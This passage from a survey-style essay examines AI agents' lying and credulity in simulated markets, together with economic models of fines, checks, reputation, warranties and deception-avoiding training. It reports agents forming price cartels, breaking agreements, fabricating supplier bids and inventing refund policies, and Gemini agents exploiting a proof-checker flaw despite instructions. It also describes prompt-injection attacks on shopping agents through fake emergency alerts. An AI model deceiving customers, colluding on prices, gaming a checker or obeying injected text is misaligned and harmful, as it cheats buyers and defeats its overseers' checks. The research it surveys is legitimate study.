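In one of these markets, three agents formed a price cartel, which they named the Bay Street Triumvirate. It broke up when one member discovered that another was selling below the agreed price and called this a "declaration of war".

A made-up example shows what the undercutting agent gains from its partners' trust. Suppose three machines serve 90 customers a day, each can costs the seller $1, and customers buy from the cheapest machine, splitting equally if prices are the same.

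| Prices charged | Undercutter's daily profit | Each partner's daily profit |
|---|---|---|
| All three keep to 2.00 | 30 | 30 |
| One charges 1.90, two keep to 2.00 | 81 | 0 |
| All three charge 1.90 | 27 | 27 |

The undercutter earns an extra 51 dollars a day, but only while the other cartel members keep their prices up. If they foresee the cut and match it, all the members earn less than they would under the agreement. Customers gain from the lower prices.

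Members of a cartel have good reason to expect undercutting, because each faces the same temptation. Joining can still make sense for an agent that expects it, since in the example a member earns 30 dollars a day until the first betrayal, whereas open competition would push prices towards cost from the start. The agent on Bay Street found out about the lower price, so it was not blindly trusting. It is harder to tell whether the undercutter lied, since it may have joined in good faith and decided to cut its price later.

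In a later competition run by Andon Labs, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 managed competing vending machines on a busy San Francisco street and e-mailed one another under pseudonyms. Vending Times reports that Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude broke 11 agreements, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi, and finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) adds that Claude fabricated supplier bids, presumably to bargain for lower prices. Suppliers have an ordinary commercial reason to doubt a buyer who claims to have a cheaper offer.

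Claude's success does not show that breaking agreements is profitable, because Claude also tried acting as a wholesaler and putting price pressure on its competitors, and it may have been better at running the business.

### Lies to customers

In Harvard's account of the first study, the specific false statements were made to customers. Some agents refused refunds by claiming that a defect was normal product variation, and others cited company policies that did not exist. Customers cannot look up a firm's internal policy, and they have less reason to doubt a routine answer about returns than a cartel member has to doubt a rival. But they have already paid, so the lie can affect only whether they press the complaint.

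Not every refusal involved a lie. The simulation charged each agent 2 dollars a day plus a fee for the text it processed, so deliberating cost money. In their reasoning logs, the agents moved from weighing each request to dismissing most of them, often without review. An agent that ignores a complaint treats the customer badly without telling them anything false.

Soltes says that the misconduct was deliberate and served to raise profits. The logs support this for agents that worked out the cost of a refund and then found an excuse. An invented policy on its own is weaker evidence, because language models sometimes state false details by mistake. To establish that the agent lied, the log would have to show that the agent knew there was no such policy. Even then, a model's written reasoning may not reflect what determines its actions, as Shi and colleagues cautioned about the plans in their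 games.

### Shoppers that read false advertisements

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) studied the buyer's side in *Magentic Marketplace*, a simulated market built mainly at Microsoft. Some of its language-model agents shop for customers, and others represent restaurants or building contractors. A shopping agent searches for businesses, asks them questions, receives offers and pays for one.

The researchers wrote the sellers' lies themselves, so only the buyers' responses were spontaneous. They added false material to a business's description and compared its sales with its sales under an honest description. Some versions claimed awards, such as a mention in the Michelin guide, or invented crowds of satisfied customers. Another warned of food poisoning at nearby restaurants. The remaining two used *prompt injection*, hiding commands in text that an agent reads as information. The milder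 one was an instruction to shopping agents to always choose the business, and the stronger one was a fake emergency alert that competitors were closed or under investigation.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 barely responded to any of these. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted them, though the stronger injection had some effect on Gemini in the restaurant market. GPT-4o and two smaller models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, did much worse. They often sent all their payments to the dishonest business when it injected commands, and the two smaller models also paid it more when it falsely claimed awards or popularity. All of these models now have successors.

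A model may pay a liar little for reasons other than scepticism. Another model, Qwen3-14B, paid the dishonest businesses very little, but it used the market so poorly that it seldom completed a payment to anyone. The better models may also have had no need to doubt the awards. They were told to find a business that offered the requested items and amenities at the lowest price, and even a real Michelin listing is irrelevant to that task. A false claim about parking or the menu would have tested belief more directly, because the shopper would have lost money by acting on it.

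The opposite mistake is to assume that when a dishonest business makes a sale, the buyer must have believed its claims. In a separate test, Bansal and colleagues found that shoppers accepted the first offer 60–100% of the time. A dishonest business that answered quickly would have won many of these sales even with an honest description.

The markets were also static. Neither side had to learn from earlier dealings, so the study cannot show whether a shopper would avoid a business that had cheated it before.

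### False proofs on a shared board

In September 2026, Google DeepMind published *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*. According to The Indian Express' *AI agents cheat, can they also catch cheaters?*, the study had 100 agents work on mathematical conjectures and share their findings through a message board, a common library and private messages. Agents made false claims by submitting fake proofs, in effect claiming to have solved the problem.

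According to Infobae's *Google detectó que su IA hace trampa cuando intenta resolver problemas matemáticos* (2026), all the agents ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro and had explicit instructions not to cheat. They solved 37 of the 71 problems in the first hour. One agent then found a flaw in the program that checked proofs, and knowledge of it spread through the library. Over the next 27 minutes, the agents began to clear the remaining problems with proofs that passed the checker but did not meet the intended conditions. One trick turned an unsolved conjecture into a trivially true statement.

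Infobae reports that 38 of the 100 agents noticed the flaw. Most of them, 24, refused to use it, and some of these reported the cheats. Another 9 deliberately exploited it, and the other 5 resisted at first, then joined in after seeing others advance faster.

The agents that cheated openly posted their method in a library that every agent could read. They could mislead only the 62 agents that did not know about the flaw. If one of those agents saw a problem marked as solved, it had little reason to doubt it, because the official checker had approved the proof and every agent had been ordered not to cheat. Being misled probably did that agent little harm, perhaps leading it to stop working on a problem that was still open.

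The objectors discovered the fraud by examining the proofs. Unlike the buyer in the market for sound and faulty goods, they could inspect the evidence directly. They then warned other agents, organised boycotts, filed complaints and proposed fixes to the checker.

### Rumours in an artificial town

Agents in Emergence's second simulation, Emergence World 2, appear to have trusted one another too much. Barkley (2026) reports in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* that the company ran seven identical worlds for 16 days, with agents based on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and other models. In one scenario, agents accepted false information from other agents without checking it and voted to "kill" one of the group.

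These are a company's claims about its own product, and they deserve little weight without an independent check. The researchers also deliberately disturbed the worlds with phishing attacks and misinformation. *Нова притеснителна симулация*, a report on the Bulgarian news site Actualno, gives the example of a false claim that human lawmakers were preparing to shut the agents' world down. An agent that repeats a planted rumour it believes isn't lying. To count lies, the company would have to trace each false statement to its source and establish what every agent along the way believed.

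The agents may have had some reason to trust each other. Verdict reports that the rules of the first Emergence World, released in May 2026, prohibited deception. If the second version kept that rule, a newcomer could reasonably have assumed at first that its neighbours rarely lied. It should still have expected more lying once it saw others steal or break rules.

Anthropic describes a more general weakness that could produce this kind of trust. It reports that agents work well together when they can treat one another as tools with defined inputs and outputs, but struggle when they have to treat other agents as lasting peers with their own goals. An agent that treats another's message as a tool's output may check it for errors but has no reason to look for a motive. Anthropic's remark is about coordination in general, and nobody has shown that this weakness caused the vote in Emergence's simulation.

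### What the records can establish

One well-documented lie is enough to show that an agent can lie without being told to. The invented return policies come close to this standard, because the instructions never mentioned deception. But they were unprompted only in the sense that no instruction called for lying. An order to maximise profit, a fee for thinking and the lack of a penalty for cheating all make dishonesty more attractive, and different incentives might have produced less of it.

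The frequency of lying is much harder to estimate, because it requires counting opportunities to lie as well as lies. For example, if Claude had made 110 agreements in the vending competition and Sol had made four, Claude's 11 violations would be 10% of its agreements and Sol's two would be 50%. Long records also give researchers many chances to find something striking. The agents in Emergence World 2 produced 7.86 million words of conversation, and the episodes that reach the press are unlikely to be typical.

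A simulation with a hundred agents counts as one independent observation, not a hundred, and there are usually few runs. DeepMind's mathematician agents all ran on the same model and read the same library, so if the first agent to find the flaw had kept quiet, the other 13 might never have cheated. Verdict reports that Claude's world in the first Emergence simulation had no recorded violence, while Grok's agents logged 183 crimes and all died within four days. A single peaceful run is weak evidence, because even if violence broke out in 95% of such worlds, one in twenty would stay peaceful. Ruling out a rate above about 14% with 95% confidence would take twenty peaceful runs in a row.

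Records of this kind also don't show whether an agent that lost money had misjudged its rival's honesty or taken a reasonable risk. Researchers can test this in a simulation because, unlike a real market, it can be saved and restarted. They could run the rest of the year many times from the day the cartel formed, tell one member in only some of the runs how often its partner had broken earlier agreements, and compare that member's earnings with and without the information.

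Even a well-replicated simulation would not settle how agents behave once companies deploy them. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told PYMNTS that simulated tests fail to capture behaviour under real economic and social pressures (*AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test*). Andon Labs and Anthropic had put an earlier Claude model in charge of a real vending shop with human customers. The model sold items at a loss, let employees talk it into discounts, and turned down 100 dollars for drinks that cost 15.

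## Trust mechanisms: reputation, checking, penalties and contracts

A buyer who underestimates how often sellers lie can lose money for a long time before experience corrects the estimate, if it ever does. Another remedy is to reduce what the seller gains from lying. Whether this protects a credulous buyer depends on who has to respond to the lie. An inspector or a court can punish a seller even if the buyer suspects nothing, but the buyer's own threat to shop elsewhere works only if the buyer notices the lie and holds it against the seller.

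### Random checks and fines

Suppose an inspector examines some of the items that sellers describe as sound. If an item proves faulty, the inspector cancels the sale, returns the buyer's money and fines the seller 100. Write c for the share of claims the inspector checks. A lie about a faulty item earns the seller 50 if nobody checks it and costs 100 if somebody does, so on average it brings in

50 × (1 − c) − 100 × c = 50 − 150c.

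This is positive only while c is below one third. The buyer in the table believes every word the seller says.

| Share of claims checked | Seller's average gain from a lie | Credulous buyer's average per encounter |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | −10 |
| 10% | 35 | −7 |
| 20% | 20 | −4 |
| 30% | 5 | −1 |
| 40% | −10 | 20 |

Below one third, sellers lie about every faulty item, and the checks help the buyer only through occasional refunds. Above one third, sellers tell the truth, so the buyer is right to trust them even though it has learned nothing.

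The mechanism depends on the seller's beliefs rather than the buyer's. The seller has to know about the checks and count the fine as a loss. An AI agent told to maximise sales revenue may have no reason to stop lying if its owner pays the fines separately.

Lying stops paying once the share of checked claims exceeds price / (price + fine). At a price of 50 and a fine of 450, one check in ten is enough. Heavy fines can therefore replace inspectors, but only if sellers can pay them. If a seller owns only 50, it can lose no more than that, so the inspector would have to check half of its claims. Requiring a deposit solves this problem, but it also keeps out honest sellers with no capital. Expensive lots also need more checking. If the fine stays at 100 and a lot sells for 250, the inspector has to check 71% of the claims.

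Often there is no inspector, so buyers do the checking. Suppose a check costs the buyer 5, and a seller caught lying still loses the sale and pays a fine of 100. Sellers would always lie if nobody checked, but buyers would not pay for checks unless some sellers lied. In equilibrium, buyers check one claim in three and sellers lie about 7% of their faulty goods, which is just enough to make a check worth its cost. A higher fine allows buyers to check less often but leaves the lying rate at 7%.

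Credulous buyers never check, but other buyers' checks can protect them. If sellers cannot tell buyers apart and at least a third of buyers are willing to check, those buyers will check often enough to keep the overall checking rate at one third. A credulous buyer then loses only about 2 per encounter to lies. If fewer than a third are willing to check, sellers lie about everything. The sceptics check every item and still average 15, while the credulous lose 10. Sellers will also lie to any buyer they can recognise as credulous, and an AI agent that runs on a well-known model may be easy to recognise.

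### When a lie can be small

A seller either calls a faulty item sound or does not, so a large enough fine can stop the lie. But many claims are numbers, which a sender can exaggerate slightly. Kartik studies senders for whom bigger lies have greater drawbacks, such as the risk of a random audit, the time a manager spends falsifying accounts, or a dislike of lying.

As before, the truth is a number between 0 and 1, and the sender wants the decision to be 0.1 above it. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the decision and the one it wants. The sender's loss now also includes k times the square of the gap between its claim and the truth.

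Honesty cannot last here, even if everyone starts out telling the truth and receivers believe them. With k at 1, a sender who added 0.01 to its claim would reduce its loss from the decision by 0.0019 and lose only 0.0001 from the lie. A small enough exaggeration always benefits the sender, because as the exaggeration shrinks, the loss from lying falls faster than the gain from the decision. Receivers learn to subtract the exaggeration, as the sophisticated investors did with the analyst's claims, so senders have to exaggerate just to be understood correctly.

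The exaggeration stops growing because each further step costs more than the one before. Over most of the scale, it settles close to the bias divided by k. Near the top, where the scale runs out, senders all claim 1. Kartik's formulas give these results for a bias of 0.1:

| Cost of lying, k | Claim when the truth is 0.50 | Numbers the receiver can work out exactly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (cheap talk) | no fixed claim | none, only whether the number is below 0.3 |
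| 0.25 | 0.85 | those below 0.62 |
| 1 | 0.60 | those below 0.86 |
| 4 | 0.52 | those below 0.96 |

Even a modest penalty for exaggeration makes claims far more informative than cheap talk, although nearly all of them are false. The sender gains nothing by exaggerating, because receivers correct for it, but still incurs the penalty. At 0.50, the penalty is 0.031 when k is 0.25 and only 0.0025 when k is 4, because the sender exaggerates so much less at the higher rate that the total penalty falls.

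Credulous receivers do worse in this market than they would if every receiver were credulous. In that case, with k equal to 1, the sender would exaggerate by 0.05. Sceptical receivers push the exaggeration up to 0.10, and a credulous newcomer among them believes all of it. A fixed charge for any false statement, however small the error, would protect the newcomer better. When all receivers are credulous, the most a sender can gain from a lie in this example is 0.01, so an average charge above that would stop it. But honest senders would pay the same charge for a rounding error.

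Another remedy is to stop asking for reports and let the sender make the decision. The receiver then loses 0.010 on average, compared with 0.031 in the most informative cheap-talk equilibrium. Wouter Dessein showed that handing over the decision is better than cheap talk when the two sides' interests are close. Kartik finds that when lying is costly, asking for a report can be better than handing over the decision. With k at 1, the receiver in this example loses about 0.0002 by asking for a report and correcting it.

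These figures also show that credulity is sometimes harmless. A credulous receiver of cheap talk does whatever the sender wants, as if it had handed over the decision, so it also loses about 0.010, a third of what a careful receiver loses in the best cheap-talk equilibrium. Here the sender and receiver want almost the same decision, whereas the seller and buyer disagree completely about every faulty item.

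Penalties for false statements do not stop sellers from staying silent. Suppose the price in the seller's market falls to 30 and the law makes false claims impossible, but sellers may say nothing. Sellers with sound goods say so, and a careful buyer concludes that all the other items are faulty and refuses them. A credulous buyer infers nothing from silence, so it still thinks such an item has a 40% chance of being sound, values it at 40, and pays 30 for something worthless. In Kartik's version of the model with silence, receivers learn almost everything as the cost of lying rises, but only because they assume the worst about a sender who withholds information. To protect the credulous buyer, the law would have to require sellers to state the condition of every item.

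### Checking half of a claim

Employers can test some of an applicant's skills but seldom all of them. In *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information*, Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2018) had 192 people play a game with the same limit. The sender gets two cards, each numbered from 1 to 9, and tells the receiver both values, truthfully or not. The receiver sees one of the actual cards and then accepts or rejects the hand. The sender earns a point if the receiver accepts. The receiver earns a point for accepting a hand that adds up to at least 11 or rejecting one that doesn't. In half of the sessions the receiver chose which card to see, and in the other half the sender chose.

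The prospect of a partial check did not make senders honest. They misreported about 80% of bad hands in both kinds of session, nearly always by claiming the hand was good. When they chose which card to show, they showed the higher one 96% of the time. A receiver who understands this should accept only if the card is at least a 7. If the higher card is a 7, 7 of the 13 possible hands are good, but if it is a 6, only 3 of 11 are.

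Receivers made the right decision 78% of the time when they chose the card and 77% when the sender chose it, which was not a significant difference. Burdea and colleagues conclude that receivers lose nothing by letting the sender choose the evidence.

That conclusion depends on the receivers' scepticism. Based on the study's published counts, a receiver who believed the sender's report unless the visible card contradicted it would have been right about 78% of the time in the sessions where receivers chose the card, but only about 59% of the time where senders chose. This calculation assumes that senders would have lied in the same way to such a receiver. The gap arises because senders rarely misreport a card they are about to show. Among the hands they claimed were good, the visible card exposed a lie in about 30% of cases when the receiver chose it and in under 4% when the sender did. A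 partial check can therefore help a trusting receiver considerably, provided the sender does not decide what to check.

### When the buyer's only sanction is to leave

Suppose there are no inspectors or fines. The buyer learns after each purchase whether the item was sound, and never again buys from a seller that lied. An honest seller averages 20 per encounter. A seller that lies about a faulty item gains 50 now but gives up all its future income from this buyer.

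Let d be the value of the next round relative to the present one. It is below 1 because the seller may be impatient and because there may be no next round. All future rounds together are worth 20d / (1 − d), so honesty pays when

20d / (1 − d) ≥ 50, which means d ≥ 5/7.

The seller must expect the equivalent of at least two and a half more encounters. Sobel's 1985 model of friends and enemies depends on a similar trade-off between present gains and future trust.

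The credulous buyer never leaves, so the seller can lie to it in every round and average 50. Keeping a record of the seller's behavior helps only if the buyer acts on it. In the dinner game, for example, the Llama agent gave its partners very low trust scores but often kept ordering the cheap dish.

If a buyer does act on lies but discovers only one in ten, d has to be at least 96%. Permanent exclusion also punishes honest mistakes, as it did with the detector that Alon and colleagues built. A seller that accidentally mislabels 5% of its faulty goods makes a bad sale in 3% of encounters, so it would lose this customer after about 33 encounters on average. The buyer can forgive a few bad sales, but then a dishonest seller can make just as many without losing the customer.

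The stakes may also change from one round to the next. With d at 90%, the seller's future income is worth 180, which is enough to keep it honest about ordinary lots but not about a rare lot more than 3.6 times as large. In Ettinger and Jehiel's game, the enemies who waited for the big round reasoned the same way.

A public record lets other buyers punish the seller on a credulous buyer's behalf. The credulous buyer can contribute to the record too, because it can report a faulty item without suspecting a lie. But this works only if most buyers read the record. After a lie is discovered, the seller can still earn 50 from every buyer who ignores the record, and it has no reputation left to protect. With d at 90%, honesty pays only if at least 71% of buyers read the record. If fewer than 60% do, even the most patient seller does better by lying. Fines required only one third of buyers to be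 willing to check.

### A new name

A seller that can change its name for free can escape the effects of a bad reputation. It lies, loses its customers and registers again with a clean record, so lying does it no lasting harm, however much it values the future. Careful buyers eventually stop trusting newcomers, which also shuts out the honest ones.

Buyers can refuse to trade with a name until it has existed for some time. When d is 90%, a wait of four rounds is enough to make starting again under a new name unprofitable, but an honest newcomer loses about a third of its expected earnings. A dishonest seller can also register ten names in advance and let them all age together. A fee for each new name avoids that problem, though honest newcomers would have to pay it too. The fee would have to be about 56, slightly more than the gain from one lie, because the seller pays it a round later.

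The other solution is to attach an agent's reputation record to someone who cannot easily be replaced. This matters especially for AI agents, because an owner can start another copy under a new name almost immediately. If the record belongs to the owner, a new agent inherits the old one's history, and a court knows whom to fine.

An owner's record can still mislead buyers. The owner may replace the model behind an agent but keep the agent's name, and the new model may behave quite differently from the one that earned the trust, so buyers would need to know when the model changed. A large owner could also spread its business across several companies.

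### Records among language models

The reputation calculation assumes that sellers think ahead and that buyers know how to read a seller's record. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can do this, using four games in which everyone gains if all cooperate but each player is tempted to act selfishly. One was the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players earn 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 3 and the cooperator earns nothing.

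The researchers instructed each of six language-model agents, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, to maximise its own points. They compared play with no mechanism to play under four kinds of mechanism: repeated games with the same partner, changing partners with visible records, mediators, and contracts. The agents made no claims about hidden facts, so the study measures cooperation, not lying.

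In the table, 0 is what players earn if everyone defects and 1 is what they earn if everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulated population in which the more successful models become more common.

| Mechanism | Average score | Score after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Same partner each round | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| New partner each round, with the partner's recent record | 0.32 | not measured |
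| The same, with the records of earlier partners too | 0.23 | not measured |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Tewolde and colleagues prove that cooperation can be an equilibrium under all four kinds of mechanism if future rounds are likely enough, although in the reputation case their main proof uses the fuller record. In these experiments there was an 80% chance of another round, which was enough. The low scores with changing partners therefore do not come from a lack of incentives. (Universal defection also remains an equilibrium in these games, and the theorem does not predict which one the players will reach.)

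One problem was that many players had bad records from the start. With changing partners, the models other than Gemini made the selfish choice in 50–100% of first rounds in two of the games. Models then defected 80–100% of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round. A record of recent moves does not show whether a player defected out of greed or to punish someone else. The fuller record was meant to help with this, but the average score was lower with it. Both scores have wide margins of error, so the extra information may not have done harm, but there is no sign that it helped.

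More surprisingly, models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record, so a good record brought little reward. In further prisoner's dilemma tests with reputation, models cooperated more when future rounds were less likely, the opposite of what the calculation for the seller predicts. Their choices evidently did not follow the seller's trade-off between present and future.

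Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, suggests that records are hard to use because an agent has to interpret a history and predict behaviour from it, whereas a contract states the new payoffs. He also warns that the results apply only to these versions of the mechanisms. The agents could vote on a contract or a mediator, but had no way to agree on what counts as a bad record. Human buyers on a trading site usually share an idea of what a one-star rating means.

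*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) did measure false statements, using simulated worlds of 20 agents, all running on GPT-5 mini. The agents build industry and armies, attack their neighbours, and draw on a shared natural resource. The researchers told them the resource could recover, but it cannot. In some runs, each agent also announces whether it will attack next turn, and whom. The researchers counted an announcement as a lie if the agent then did something else, so their figures include honest changes of plan.

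By this measure, 44% of announcements were false when the instructions did not mention lying, and 65% when they permitted it. Most false announcements were bluffs, in which an agent threatened an attack it did not carry out, or diversions, in which it attacked someone other than the agent it had named. Only 0.4–2% were promises of peace followed by an attack.

Showing agents how often each neighbour had kept its word barely changed the overall rate of false announcements or the number of attacks, but it made broken promises of peace even rarer. A diversion can hurt a trusting neighbour just as badly as a broken promise of peace, which Bhandary and colleagues regard as the worst kind of lie. An agent that hears its neighbour announce an attack on someone else has the same reason to lower its guard as one that hears a promise of peace. More agents survived and more of the shared resource was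 left when agents could see the records, but the study does not show that this happened because they had stopped believing liars.

The researchers also tried telling every agent how much of the shared resource remained. The rate of false announcements stayed between 65% and 70%, with fewer diversions and more bluffs. The information was about the environment, not the agents' past conduct, so it gave them no new way to catch a liar. According to the abstract, it reduced depletion of the resource, but in the detailed results depletion increased in the richer worlds, where the share left at the end fell from 73% to 57%. Each condition had only five runs at each resource level.

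### Warranties, contracts and mediators

A warranty can protect the credulous buyer without an inspector. If the seller must pay the buyer 60 whenever an item it called sound turns out to be faulty, a lie earns the seller 50 and costs it 60. The buyer only has to notice the fault and ask for the money, without proving that the seller lied, so even a buyer who attributes every bad purchase to honest error can claim. The warranty does not ruin an honest seller that makes mistakes. If it mislabels 5% of its faulty goods, it loses 10 on each mislabelled item, or 0.30 per encounter on average.

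The warranty has to be compulsory, because a credulous buyer would not ask for one. It fails if the seller disappears before paying a claim. A third party can prevent this by holding the buyer's payment, and a deposit from the seller, until the buyer has tried the item. This works only for faults that show up in use. Someone who takes bad investment advice may never find out whether the adviser lied or the market fell.

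The contracts in *CoopEval* change payoffs in a similar way. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, two players can agree that anyone who defects against a cooperator must transfer 2 points to the cooperator. The defector then ends up with 1 point instead of 3, and the cooperator with 2 instead of 0. Each player now does best by cooperating whatever the other does, so a mistaken belief about the other player no longer lowers its payoff.

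A mediator gives similar protection by choosing moves for the players who delegate to it. It can announce in advance that it will cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect on behalf of a player who delegates alone. Delegating is then never worse than playing for oneself. A trusting player who delegates is safe and needs to trust only the mediator, because the mediator does not cooperate with anyone who has not delegated.

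Contracts and mediators both worked well on average, but they did not protect every participant equally. Each agent proposed a contract or a mediator, and the group voted on which proposal to use. Under contracts, the two Gemini agents scored 1.06 and 1.14, above the 1 they would have earned if everyone had cooperated. Claude scored 0.56 and GPT-4o 0.45. Because universal cooperation produces the largest total payoff in these games, the agents that scored above 1 did so at others' expense. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts, but its score varied too much to tell how much this hurt it.

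GPT-4o, an older model, scored only 0.24 with mediators. In some cases it identified delegating as its best choice but then chose at random to stay unpredictable. A default that enrols everyone unless they object might have helped it.

The trust game, which most resembles buying from a stranger, was also the hardest to write contracts for. One player decides whether to invest, and the other decides whether to share the proceeds or keep them. Most models' contracts made cooperation an equilibrium in only 50–67% of cases, compared with 83% for Claude's. A standard contract written by an expert would avoid many of these failures, and a credulous agent would not have to judge terms drafted by the party that wants to exploit it. Tewolde says tests against deceptive and exploitative opponents are still under way.

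### Training a sender without a motive to deceive

Fines, records and contracts make lying unprofitable for a sender that would otherwise lie. The developer of an AI agent can also change what the agent is trained to pursue. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt) proposes marking certain parts of the world as "delicate", meaning the agent should not use them as a means to an end. In training, the agent gets credit only for effects of its actions that do not pass through the delicate parts. To discourage manipulation, the developer can treat another agent's decision as delicate.

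*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane et al., 2023) applies this idea to deception, using a definition from earlier work by Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues. A sender deceives a receiver about a statement if the sender intentionally causes the receiver's decision, the receiver falsely believes the statement, and the sender does not believe it. This is narrower than Sobel's definition, which requires neither an intention nor a false belief.

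The definition relies on behaviour alone. To test whether the sender intended to cause a decision, one checks what it would do if that decision were already fixed. In one example, a commander knows whether its army is strong or weak and either defends its position or retreats. An enemy sees this move and attacks only if the commander retreats. Suppose the commander gains 2 if there is no attack, and 1 for making the move that suits its strength. A weak commander gets 2 for defending and 1 for retreating, so it defends, and the enemy wrongly takes it to be strong. If the enemy were certain not to attack, the weak commander would retreat and get 3. It therefore defends to prevent the attack, so the bluff counts as deception.

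Farquhar and colleagues propose a method that would score the commander as if its move had no effect on the enemy's decision. A weak commander then scores 1 more by retreating than by defending, so it learns to retreat. In the real game, this honesty lowers its score by 1 because the enemy attacks.

Sahbane and colleagues compared this training with *shielding*, in which a monitor looks for unsafe policies and replaces them with a safe one. In two simple games, both methods prevented deception, and shielding tended to earn the agent more. That may be because shielding intervenes only when the monitor finds an unsafe policy, while the training also removes the agent's reason to influence others honestly.

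Path-specific training would have more difficulty with the seller's market than with the war game. The weak commander has a direct reason to retreat, but the seller's words affect its income only through the buyer's decision. If training ignores that effect, the seller has no reason either to lie or to tell the truth. If it called half of its goods sound at random, a credulous buyer would still lose 5 per encounter. A small extra reward for accurate descriptions would solve this, because the seller would have no competing incentive to lie.

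Even the most credulous buyer could deal safely with an agent that had no motive to deceive. But sellers choose and train their own agents, and the buyer cannot see how they did so. Tewolde and colleagues likewise object that moral instructions and fine-tuning work only if users or developers choose to apply them. Fines can give owners some reason to choose honest agents, because owners then have to pay for their agents' lies.
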